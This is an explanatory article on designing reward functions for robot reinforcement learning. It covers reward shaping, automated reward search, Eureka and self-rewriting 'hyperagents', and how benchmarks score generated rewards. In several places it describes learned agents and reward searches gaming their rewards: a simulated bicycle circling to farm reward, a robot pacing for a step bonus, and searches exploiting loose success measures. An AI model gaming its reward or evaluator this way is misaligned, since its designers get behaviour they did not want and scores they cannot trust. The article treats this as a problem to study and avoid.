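# Can agents improve their own reward-specification procedures?

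## Reward functions and why they are hard to design

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Roboticists use it to teach robots to walk, climb and handle objects. Before learning starts, someone has to decide what earns the reward, a task called reward design. This is hard because the robot will learn whatever behaviour the reward favours, including behaviour nobody wanted. For a long time people designed rewards by hand. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to design them, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write computer code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced agents that also rewrite their own method of writing rewards.

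A four-legged robot being trained to walk forward reads its sensors (joint angles, body tilt) many times a second and sends commands to its motors. The rule that turns readings into commands is the policy, usually a neural network that starts with random settings. The reward function is code that takes the robot's state at each moment and returns a number. A learning algorithm runs the policy, records which actions led to high total reward, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. This takes millions of steps and many falls, so researchers do most of it in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the robot and the ground.

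The reward functions that people write for such robots typically combine one or two terms for tracking a target with a larger number of terms that constrain how the robot moves. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one positive term, which is largest when the robot's velocity matches a commanded velocity, and several weighted penalties that keep its pose, joint torques and joint speeds within reasonable limits. *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025) uses two tracking terms and eleven regularisation terms for things such as collisions, joint acceleration and sudden changes of torque.

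Each term in a reward function needs a weight and often a shape. For a 270-gram quadruped, *Around the World* (2026) sets the weight for tracking forward speed at 3.0, for turning at 1.5, for time the feet spend in the air at 1.2, and for slipping feet at −1.5. The forward-speed term is 3.0 × exp(−e²/0.005), where e is the error in speed. An error of 0.05 earns 1.8 of the 3 points, an error of 0.1 earns 0.4, and an error of 0.2 earns about 0.001. Somebody had to choose the 0.005, and a robot that starts far from the commanded speed gets almost no guidance from this term alone.

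Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that reward functions are hard to design because one number has to balance several competing aims. Their example is a humanoid robot that must push a heavy box to a target. The robot has to walk, keep its balance, make contact and push smoothly, and putting too much weight on any of these disrupts the others. If most of the reward is for the box reaching the target, the robot may learn to throw the box.

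### The reward design problem

Lee and colleagues also give the problem a formal statement, which builds on earlier work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. It has five ingredients:

- an instruction I, such as "walk forward";
- an environment E, meaning what the robot can sense, what it can do, and how the world responds;
- a space 𝓡 of possible reward functions;
- a learning algorithm L, which takes an environment and a reward function and returns a trained policy;
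- a score function S, which rates how well a policy's behaviour fits the instruction.

The aim is to find a reward function R* such that

R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I), over all R in 𝓡.

In the formula, L(E, R) is the policy produced by training on reward R, and S scores that policy. The designer wants the R whose policy scores highest, even if that R does not resemble S. The learning algorithm's maximisation of reward is therefore nested inside the designer's maximisation of the score.

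Solving the reward design problem takes a lot of computation. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, the designer can learn a policy's score only by submitting the policy. Testing a reward function therefore requires training a robot on it, and the resulting score doesn't show which of a dozen terms was at fault.

People mostly design reward functions by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world, where the agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. 53% of them wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would not have done what the expert intended. The experts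 had only four numbers to set, so these failures are hard to blame on the complexity of the task. They tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, but a learning algorithm adds rewards up over time, and rewards that look sensible at each moment can favour the wrong behaviour when added together.

### Why not reward the goal itself?

An obvious choice of reward is the score itself, such as 1 for reaching the far wall and 0 for everything else. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why this tends to work badly. First, the agent has nothing to learn from until it happens to reach the goal or improve its score, which can take prohibitively long. Second, some ways of reaching the goal are undesirable. For example, a simulated humanoid rewarded only for distance might run with flailing arms or roll along the ground.

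Rewards that are rare in this way are called sparse, and they can slow learning even in fairly simple walkers. In *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023), a two-legged walker learned more slowly from a sparse reward than from rewards with added terms for forward speed or for the correct sequence of leg positions. The two added terms together gave the fastest learning and the longest walks.

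A reward can also mislead a learner even when it is frequent. Suppose a quadruped robot should raise its torso as high as possible, and its reward at each moment is the torso's height. Straightening the legs raises the reward immediately. Jumping would raise it further, but a jump starts with a crouch, which lowers the torso, and a clumsy jump ends in a fall. A learner that follows small improvements will therefore tend to settle on standing tall. This is a local optimum, meaning that it earns more than any similar behavior but less than some behavior that is quite different. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in their robot experiments.

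### A worked example

A chain of five positions shows both the problem with sparse rewards and a partial solution. A robot starts at position 0, and the goal is position 4. At each step it moves one place forward or back, except that a move back from position 0 leaves it there. Arriving at position 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else earns a reward. As is usual, the reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, for each step it comes after the first. Walking straight to the goal is therefore worth 0.9³ = 0.729, because the reward arrives on the fourth step.

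An untrained robot has none of this information and moves at random. It takes 20 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time. That is manageable, but the average grows roughly with the square of the distance, and would be 10,100 if the goal were at position 100. A real quadruped has a dozen joints, and moving them at random is unlikely ever to get it across a room. Learning is slow even after the robot reaches the goal. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a running estimate of how much each action in each state is worth. In its simplest form, the first success raises only the estimate for the last step, the move from position 3 to position 4, and each later success extends the increase roughly one position further back.

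So a designer adds a bonus, say 0.5 for every step forward, which gives the robot feedback from its first move. But the robot can also collect the bonus, step back without penalty, and collect it again. The table gives the discounted total for three behaviors under three rewards. The last column uses a different kind of bonus.

| Behaviour | Goal only | Goal plus 0.5 per forward step | Goal plus potential-based shaping |
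| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.729 | 2.449 | 4.729 |
| Step back once on the way | 0.590 | 2.483 | 4.590 |
| Pace between 0 and 1 for ever | 0 | 2.632 | 4.000 |

With the simple bonus, pacing for ever scores higher than reaching the goal. Researchers teaching a simulated bicycle to ride to a target had a similar problem. In their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded riding towards the target but did not punish riding away from it, and the bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward without doing what its designer wanted.

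The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which stands for how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, add to the ordinary reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the chain, a natural potential is minus the number of steps left: −4, −3, −2, −1, and 0 at the goal. The step from 0 to 1 earns 0.9 × (−3) − (−4) = 1.3, and the step back from 1 to 0 earns 0.9 × (−4) − (−3) = −0.6. The remaining forward steps earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the last also earns the goal reward of 1. The robot now gets informative feedback from its first move and is penalized for stepping back.

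Every total in the shaping column is exactly 4 more than the total for the goal alone. When the discounted bonuses along a path are added up, the potential of each position after the start is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves only −Φ of the starting position, which is 4 here, whatever the robot does afterwards. Since shaping adds the same amount to every behaviour's total, it cannot change how the behaviours rank.

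The general theorem is that if the added reward has the form above, the same policies are optimal with and without it. In Klassen's version of the proof, the shaping lowers the true long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Without discounting (γ = 1), these equations also require the potential to be zero at the end state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form may make the best policy a bad one unless the designer knows more about the environment.

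This result is strong, but it doesn't cover how fast a learner will find the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell did report substantial savings in learning time, but their experiments, shown in Klassen's slides, used small grid worlds. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed, though the shaped rewards were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates already include the potential. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start that depends on how well the designer guesses which states are promising. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which nobody knows until the problem is solved.

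The theorem also takes the original reward as given, so if that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the mistake. Many of the terms in the quadruped rewards above are not of this form. A penalty on joint torque, for example, deliberately changes which way of walking is best.

### Rewards that differ from the designer's objective

For a learner with unlimited time and memory, the ideal reward is one whose best policy is exactly the one the designer wants. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed that a different reward can be better for an actual learner, whose time and memory are limited.

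Singh, Lewis and Barto set up the hungry-and-thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues later borrowed. Food sits in one corner and water in another. The agent's score, called fitness, goes up by one for each time step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For each function, they let agents learn over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and measured their fitness.

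Many reward functions beat the best one based on fitness alone. The best of them gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. In effect, it penalized thirst slightly when the agent was hungry, though thirst is not part of the fitness score. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Fitness peaked when the rewards for the two hungry states differed by 0.04, and rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive produced agents that drank when they should have been eating.

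In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. By definition, it does at least as well as the fitness-based reward if that reward is among the candidates. The experiments show that it can do much better, because fitness accumulates over the agent's whole lifetime, including the time when it is still learning.

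The advantage of a modified reward comes from the learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with an artificial bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it and could not remember where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, compared with about one every 170 when moving at random. When they added a large reward for actions it had not tried recently in the same place, it ate about one every 13 steps. An agent that could keep track of where it had searched ate about one every 9. In another experiment, they varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. The modified reward helped most at intermediate depths and stopped helping once the bird could plan 8 steps ahead, which was enough to solve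 the problem outright.

These worlds are tiny, so the sizes of the effects may not hold for robots. The principle probably does, and it implies that a reward function is good only relative to the learner that uses it. Booth and colleagues tested this by ranking thousands of reward functions under different learning algorithms and settings, and found that the rankings were largely uncorrelated. A reward function that works very well with one algorithm may be among the worst with another, so judging it requires training an agent on it, not just reading it.

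### Searching for rewards before language models

If the best reward is hard to guess but easy to test, it is natural to search for it automatically. Singh, Lewis and Barto did this by brute force, which works for a reward with four parameters but not many more. The following year, several groups looked for faster methods. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) adjusted the reward in small steps, using the experience the agent gathered as it acted.

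*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming to search for reward functions, mutating and recombining the small programs that did best. On the hungry-and-thirsty task, the evolved reward programs beat the best reward function found by brute-force search, partly because they were not limited to a fixed set of values. Irrelevant inputs slowed the search only a little. A longer study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), found that such a search might be most useful when an agent must cope with many environments, when the environment changes, or when the agent has little time to learn.

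Nine years later, Faust and colleagues applied the idea to simulated bodies with many joints. They kept the terms of the standard hand-written rewards and let an automatic search choose the weights. For each task, the search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and used the results so far to pick the next set of weights to try. On the hardest task, a humanoid that should travel as far as possible, the searched reward improved on the standard one by 489%, even though a similar search had tuned the settings of the comparison agents' learning algorithm. That figure is for one of the two learning algorithms they tried, and the gains on simpler bodies were relatively small.

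In the same experiments, one task was to make a humanoid stand up. A search that optimized for the standard score produced a loop of jumping and falling, while one that optimized for height alone produced a humanoid that rose steadily to just above kneeling. Neither humanoid stood up properly, although each behavior was the best its search had found by its own measure.

In all this work, a person still supplied either a list of terms to weight or a set of variables to combine. A language model can write the terms itself from the simulator's source code and a sentence describing the task, as in Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka.

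### Reward, procedure, improver, evaluator

When a program writes the reward, improvement could happen at four levels. These levels need separate names because it is easy to credit progress at one to another.

| Level | What it is | For the walking robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward function | Code that gives a number for each moment of behaviour | Points for matching the commanded speed, minus penalties for slipping and jerking |
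| Reward-design procedure | Everything that turns a task description into a reward function | The prompts, code and tools around a language model, and any search loop |
| Improver | Whatever changes the procedure | An engineer who edits the prompt, or a program that does so |
| Evaluator | The measure of success for trained policies, and through them for rewards and procedures | Accuracy in following a commanded speed, or torso height |

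In Faust and colleagues' experiments, the reward function was a weighted sum, the procedure was the search over weights, and the evaluator was distance or height. The improvers were Faust, Francis and Mehta, who had designed the search and could have redesigned it. The search could produce ever better rewards over 1,000 trials, but it could not change its own code, which makes it a fixed procedure. Eureka is also a fixed procedure, though a far more flexible one.

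A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts: a task agent, which here writes reward functions, and a meta agent, which modifies the task agent and can modify itself. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the program cannot modify the evaluator.

If a robot walks better after a long run of such a system, that is only weak evidence that the reward-writing procedure has improved, because a fixed procedure can also hit on one good reward for one task. Showing that the procedure has improved requires a held-out task, one the system never practised on, where the new procedure must write a reward from scratch. Showing that the meta agent has improved is harder, because it requires a comparison showing that the later meta agent produces better procedures than the earlier one did from the same starting point.

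The question is whether an improver can rewrite a reward-design procedure so that the resulting rewards train better policies than rewards from a fixed procedure or a human expert. Performance is measured on held-out tasks by an evaluator the improver cannot modify.

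## How robot benchmarks score a designed reward

Researchers score a reward function through the policy it produces, using a measure of success that the function need not contain.

In one of the tasks that Ma and colleagues used to test Eureka, a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal has to follow randomly chosen commands for its forward, sideways and turning speeds. Its score is minus the sum of its errors in linear and angular velocity, so perfect tracking would score 0. Eureka's language model receives a one-sentence description of the task and the simulator code that defines what the robot can sense, but not the human-written reward that came with the task. It writes a reward function, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on that function while recording the score at intervals. Once Eureka's search has selected a reward, Ma and colleagues train five new policies on it, take each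 policy's best score across ten checkpoints, and average the five scores. They do the same for the human-written reward.

### The test suites

A benchmark suite is a set of tasks with ready-made measures. Ma and colleagues used the Isaac Gym and Dexterity suites, and Lee and colleagues used ManiSkill and HumanoidBench. Zhang and colleagues tested their hyperagents on a model of the Go2, a four-legged robot, in the Genesis simulator.

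| Suite | Robots | Tasks | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac Gym, 9 tasks | Quadruped, humanoid, quadcopter, arm, single hands and others | Running, hovering, opening a cabinet, turning an object | A different quantity for each task, such as speed or time spent balancing |
| Dexterity, 20 tasks | Two five-fingered hands | Catching, stacking blocks, opening a bottle | Usually a pass mark, such as an object within 0.03 of its target |
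| ManiSkill, 12 tasks | Arm at a table | Picking and placing, rolling, inserting a peg or a charger | A pass mark, such as an object close enough to its target |
| HumanoidBench, 4 tasks | Humanoid | Pushing an object, going through a door, delivering a package, shooting a basketball | A pass mark for each task |
| Genesis with a Go2 | Quadruped | Walking and other movements | For one task, the height of the torso |

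All of these tests take place in simulation, except those for DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares many such methods, DrEureka's developers asked the language model for stable and smooth motion and then compared the resulting policies on a real robot. A high score in the other suites shows that a policy works in the simulator's physics, which may differ from the real world in friction, motor delays and much else.

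The measures are also cruder than the task descriptions. One Dexterity task is for two hands to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but a run succeeds once the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. Another task, DoorOpenInward, is described as closing an open door, but its success formula requires the door handles to be more than 0.5 apart, which presumably means the door is open. A system can work around a faulty description by trial and error only if it has access to the scores.

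Even within one suite, papers use different measures. Lee and colleagues report how often the humanoid passes each HumanoidBench task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses two other tasks from the suite, walking and crawling, and scores them by average forward speed as a fraction of 1 metre per second. The two papers' scores are therefore not directly comparable.

### Putting scores on one scale

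A success rate is the share of trial runs that pass, so it has the same scale for every task. Isaac Gym's scores don't. A quadcopter's score is minus its distance from a target, and a balancing robot's score is a length of time. To average over such tasks, Ma and colleagues use the human-normalised score:

(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each word stands for the average task score of policies trained on one kind of reward. That reward is the one under test for "Method", the hand-written one for "Human", and the task score itself for "Sparse".

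Suppose ANYmal scores −2.0 when trained on the sparse reward, −0.8 on the human reward and −0.5 on a generated one. The generated reward's normalised score is (−0.5 + 2.0) / |−0.8 + 2.0| = 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, which means it improved on the sparse reward by 25% more than the human reward did.

A small denominator can inflate the score. If the human reward had scored −1.9, barely better than the sparse one, the same generated reward would get 1.5 / 0.1 = 15. Ma and colleagues had several such outliers, so for their headline average they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. This keeps one task from dominating the average, but it also hides how far a method falls below 0 when it fails. A method that scores 3 on one task and does no better than the sparse reward on two others averages 1, the same as a method that matches the human reward on all three. The average is therefore hard to interpret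 without the scores for each task.

### Ratings from a vision-language model

A success rate doesn't show how the robot succeeded. For example, a humanoid passes the delivery task even if it kicks the package to its destination. Lee and colleagues therefore add an alignment rating. They record five videos of each trained policy and give each video, with the instruction, to GPT-4.1, a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images). GPT-4.1 rates each video four times on a scale from 1 (complete misalignment) to 5 (perfect alignment), and they rescale the average to between 0 and 1.

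Their system also uses a vision-language model, GPT-5, to choose between rewards during the search. The search therefore favours behaviour that GPT-5 judges to be right, and another OpenAI model grades the result. Any flaws that both models miss would inflate the rating.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares benchmark scores with human ratings. Two of its authors watched 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how fully the robot completed its task. The rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores, where 1 means the same order, was 0.78 on Meta-World, a suite of simple tasks for a robot arm. It was only 0.36 on Assistax, where an arm helps a person with things like eating or scratching an itch, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench.

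These low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters' judgments were more generous than the benchmark's scores, probably because a video rarely shows whether the tool is really touching the person. On HumanoidBench, their judgments were much harsher. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's built-in reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, so that reward probably leaves out something the raters could see.

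The study also tested a vision-language model, Claude Opus 5, on the same question. Its ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as the humans' ratings on poor policies, and slightly closer on middling ones. On the best policies, it was off by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. Such a judge would be least useful late in a search, when most of the candidates are good. The study was small, with two raters who knew the tasks well, and it did not test GPT-4.1. The raters also agreed less about whether a movement looked natural (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83), so part of what an alignment rating is meant to measure may not have a settled answer.

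### Luck and selection

Two policies trained on the same reward can turn out quite differently, because each network starts with random weights and each robot meets random situations. This variation matters a lot when a search picks the best of many candidates.

Suppose that 16 reward functions are equally good. Each gives a success rate of 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs. A search that trains one policy on each and keeps the best will report a success rate of about 68%. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected lead of the best of n equal candidates, in standard deviations, is

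n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x. This comes to 0.56 for two candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. One run of Eureka tries 80 candidates, in five rounds of 16, and trains a single policy on each.

Retraining with the winning reward corrects for luck in the first run. In the example above, the winner's success rate would fall back to 50% on average. Ma and colleagues give each final reward five new training runs, and without these their results would be much weaker evidence. Selection does find better rewards when the candidates differ in true quality. If true quality varied as much as luck in the example, with a standard deviation of 10 points each, the best of 16 would appear to lead the average by 25 points, and half of that lead would remain after retraining.

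Some bias may remain in the final numbers. Ma and colleagues repeat the whole search five times for each task and report the best of the five. If they choose it by its retrained score, the winner among five equally good rewards would still score too high by about half the standard deviation of single training runs (1.16/√5 ≈ 0.52). Scoring each policy by its best checkpoint also favors rewards that make learning erratic. On Dexterity, Eureka's rewards had less smooth learning curves than the human ones, so this rule may help Eureka slightly.

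Retraining corrects for luck but not for tuning to the test measure. Eureka ranks candidate rewards by the same score that Ma and colleagues report at the end. This is fine if the score captures everything the designer wants. If the score has a gap, as the kettle measure does, a search has 80 chances to find a reward that exploits it, and the final score won't reveal that. Lee and colleagues' method doesn't use the benchmark score during its search, so the score is a more independent test of that method than of Eureka.

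Selection bias can also arise when people choose between reward-design procedures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* started from Lee and colleagues' method, tried 24 versions of a procedure on four Meta-World tasks, and stopped at one whose success rate was 0.21 higher than the original method's. Picking the best of 24 on four tasks invites this bias, so the paper also ranked the methods using only tasks that had played no part in development. The new procedure and a close variant still ranked above all six published methods tested.

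### Equal compute

A method that trains more policies, or trains them for longer, has more chances to find a good reward. Eureka trains up to 400 policies per task across its five searches before the final tests. The human-written reward needs no search, though its author may have discarded many attempts before publishing it.

To compare methods on equal terms, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* allowed almost all of them 40 trained policies per search, with the same learning algorithm and language model. For Eureka, this meant eight candidates per round instead of 16. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of reward functions, did best on three of the four suites. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD trained about a tenth as much and did worse, but by less than its smaller budget would suggest. Some of the differences between methods reported in earlier papers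 may therefore have come from different budgets, learning algorithms or language models.

The same researchers' search for a better procedure shows how easily the effects of compute and design can be confused. Their second-to-last family of versions beat the starting method by only 0.01, using about 13 million simulator steps per search. The final version beat it by 0.21, using 40 million. The final version also chose policy checkpoints differently and no longer stopped training early, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of these changes. The starting method also had the larger budget, so comparing the final version with it is fairer than comparing the final version with the second-to-last family.

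### How strong is the hand-written baseline?

The human rewards in Isaac Gym and Dexterity are a reasonably serious baseline. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote these rewards, and Ma and colleagues kept learning settings that had been chosen to suit them, which gives the human rewards an advantage.

The baseline for HumanoidBench is much weaker. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on its hand-written rewards succeeded about 5% of the time according to their chart, or 8% according to their text, which is a low bar to beat. The alignment ratings disadvantage the human-written rewards even more, because the people who wrote those rewards had never seen the instructions used in the experiments. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote some, including one that tells the humanoid to stand behind the package and maintain contact while pushing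 it.

A hand-written reward may also work less well with a new learner. When Booth and colleagues ranked reward functions, the correlation between rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12 if just the learning rate or the discount factor changed. A search that tests every candidate on the learner in use adapts to that learner, whereas an old benchmark reward is not adjusted. The comparison would be fairer if an expert could revise the old reward using as many training runs as the search.

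In a study by Booth and colleagues, 30 experts, most of them PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The makers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Almost all (97%) added rewards for something other than the goal, although every available algorithm could learn the task without these extra rewards.

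Many of the reward functions that failed to encode the task did work in easy conditions. When food and water were in neighbouring corners of the grid, 83% of the final reward functions encoded the task correctly, compared with 47% for opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made staying hungry the best policy when the food was far away, a flaw that a designer who had tested only the easy layout would have missed.

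Booth and colleagues also retrained agents on every participant's reward functions with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of the three algorithms. In one case, the rejected reward kept the agent fed for 138,092 time steps over the course of training, and the submitted one for 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. The criterion is rather strict, since participants only had to do well with the algorithm they chose themselves, and the results come from one small grid world. Still, they suggest that a reward reported as "better than a human expert" can be one that only beat a quick attempt made for a different learning algorithm.

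Published baselines can be hard even to reproduce. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. Only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. For eight papers, the researchers explained how they had designed the reward, and in every case they had used trial and error.

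### Checking a reward against preferences

Training a policy is an expensive way to discover that a reward function is wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a cheaper check called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares recorded runs, or trajectories, and decides which are better. The reward function implies a ranking of its own, by the total reward that each run would earn. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

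σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. Full agreement gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

Their example is a car that can drive safely (total reward 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward therefore favours this gamble over staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward and most people agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

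Muslimani and colleagues tested the idea with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty task. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95% with an added chart of the rankings. The study shows that people can use the coefficients well, but not that the coefficients capture what a human expert wants, because the "expert" preferences behind them came from the task's own score.

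A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's judgments. One of its authors compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of the lander's reward function. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six practitioners who had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time for the five who hadn't. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but one more successful reward in the group of five could have changed that.

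The coefficient also has limits that a larger study wouldn't remove. A reward function can agree perfectly with a person's ranking and still give a policy too little guidance to learn from. And the ranking covers only recorded behaviour, while a policy in training may produce behaviour that nobody has ranked.

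## Searching over reward code with a fixed procedure

Eureka set the pattern for most later systems that use a language model to write reward functions. Ma and colleagues built it from GPT-4, a simulator and a short loop of ordinary code. The loop revises reward functions many times, but its prompts and rules stay the same across tasks.

### How Eureka works

Eureka's prompt contains the task description, such as "To open the cabinet door", and an extract from the simulator's code, which gives the model the names of the variables it may use. The prompt also includes advice that is not specific to any task, such as to return each term of the reward separately as well as the total.

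A round of the search has three steps:

1. The model writes 16 reward functions, independently of one another. Some of them don't run, but in every environment tested at least one of the first 16 did.
2. Eureka trains one policy on each function that runs and picks the reward whose policy scores highest.
3. It records how each term of that reward changed during training, along with the score, and puts this record into the prompt for the next round. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.

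After five rounds, the search returns the best reward from any round. But each new round builds on the winner of the previous round, even if an earlier round had a better one. To save space, the prompt includes only that winner and its record, leaving out other attempts that have already failed.

The prompt also contains advice on reading the record. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a term's value hardly changes during training, the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. If one term is much larger than the others, the model should shrink it.

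### One reward and its revision

Suppose a quadruped should walk forward at 1 metre per second, and its score is minus its average error in speed. A first reward might look like this:

```python
def compute_reward(forward_speed, torso_height, joint_torques):
    speed = exp(-(forward_speed - 1.0)**2 / 0.01)
    upright = 1.0 * (torso_height > 0.25)
    effort = -0.001 * sum(joint_torques**2)
    total = speed + upright + effort
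    return total, {"speed": speed, "upright": upright, "effort": effort}
```

Training on it could produce the following record (the numbers, like the code, are invented):

| | Early | Midway | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| speed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| upright | 0.35 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| effort | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Score | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The robot has learned to stand still. Standing earns the full bonus for staying upright, while the speed term is practically zero at anything below about 0.7 metres per second. A score of −1.00 would not show this, but a speed term that never moves does. The model might respond by widening the speed term, doubling its weight and cutting the bonus:

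```python
    speed = 2.0 * exp(-(forward_speed - 1.0)**2 / 0.5)
    upright = 0.2 * (torso_height > 0.25)
```

Excluding the effort penalty, the robot now earns 0.47 per step for standing still, 0.60 for creeping forward at 0.1 metres per second, and 2.2 for walking at the target speed, so each small gain in speed increases its reward. Eureka would train a policy on this revision and on 15 others.

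### Comparison with expert rewards

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which is 24 of 29 overall, or 83%. In the paper's abstract, 83% is the share of tasks on which Eureka outperformed experts, so ties are apparently counted as wins there. The average improvement was 52% on the human-normalised scale.

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. When the model was given only the score, without reward reflection, the average normalised score on Isaac Gym fell by 28.6%, and it fell most for robots with many joints. Two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than a single round of 32, so the revisions helped beyond providing more attempts. Results were worse with the older GPT-3.5, though still at or above the human level on most Isaac Gym tasks.

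Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks, so the model wasn't just reproducing familiar rewards. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human-written reward on a selection of Dexterity tasks, the result beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka every time. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

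In Eureka's most striking demonstration, a simulated hand spins a pen. The researchers first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka wrote, and then continued training it with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. Policies trained only on the first stage, or on spinning from scratch, couldn't complete a single spin. The idea of splitting the task in two came from people, not from Eureka.

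In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later reran Eureka with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared it with the published human results. With an average of 80 trained policies per Dexterity task, Eureka did worse than the human reward on three tasks: putting an object in a bucket (75% success against 87%), opening a bottle (88% against 91%) and stacking blocks (67% against 69%). With an average of 58 policies, it did worse on ten tasks, and its success on these three dropped to 43%, 25% and 12%.

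In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka with a small model, GPT-4o-mini. It reached less than half of the human success rate on the same three tasks, even with 512 candidates for each. The failure on the bottle task is particularly bad because, according to Yang and colleagues' figures, a policy trained only on the success signal opens the bottle 91% of the time. A poor generated reward can therefore be much worse than no reward design at all.

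### Separating the terms from their weights

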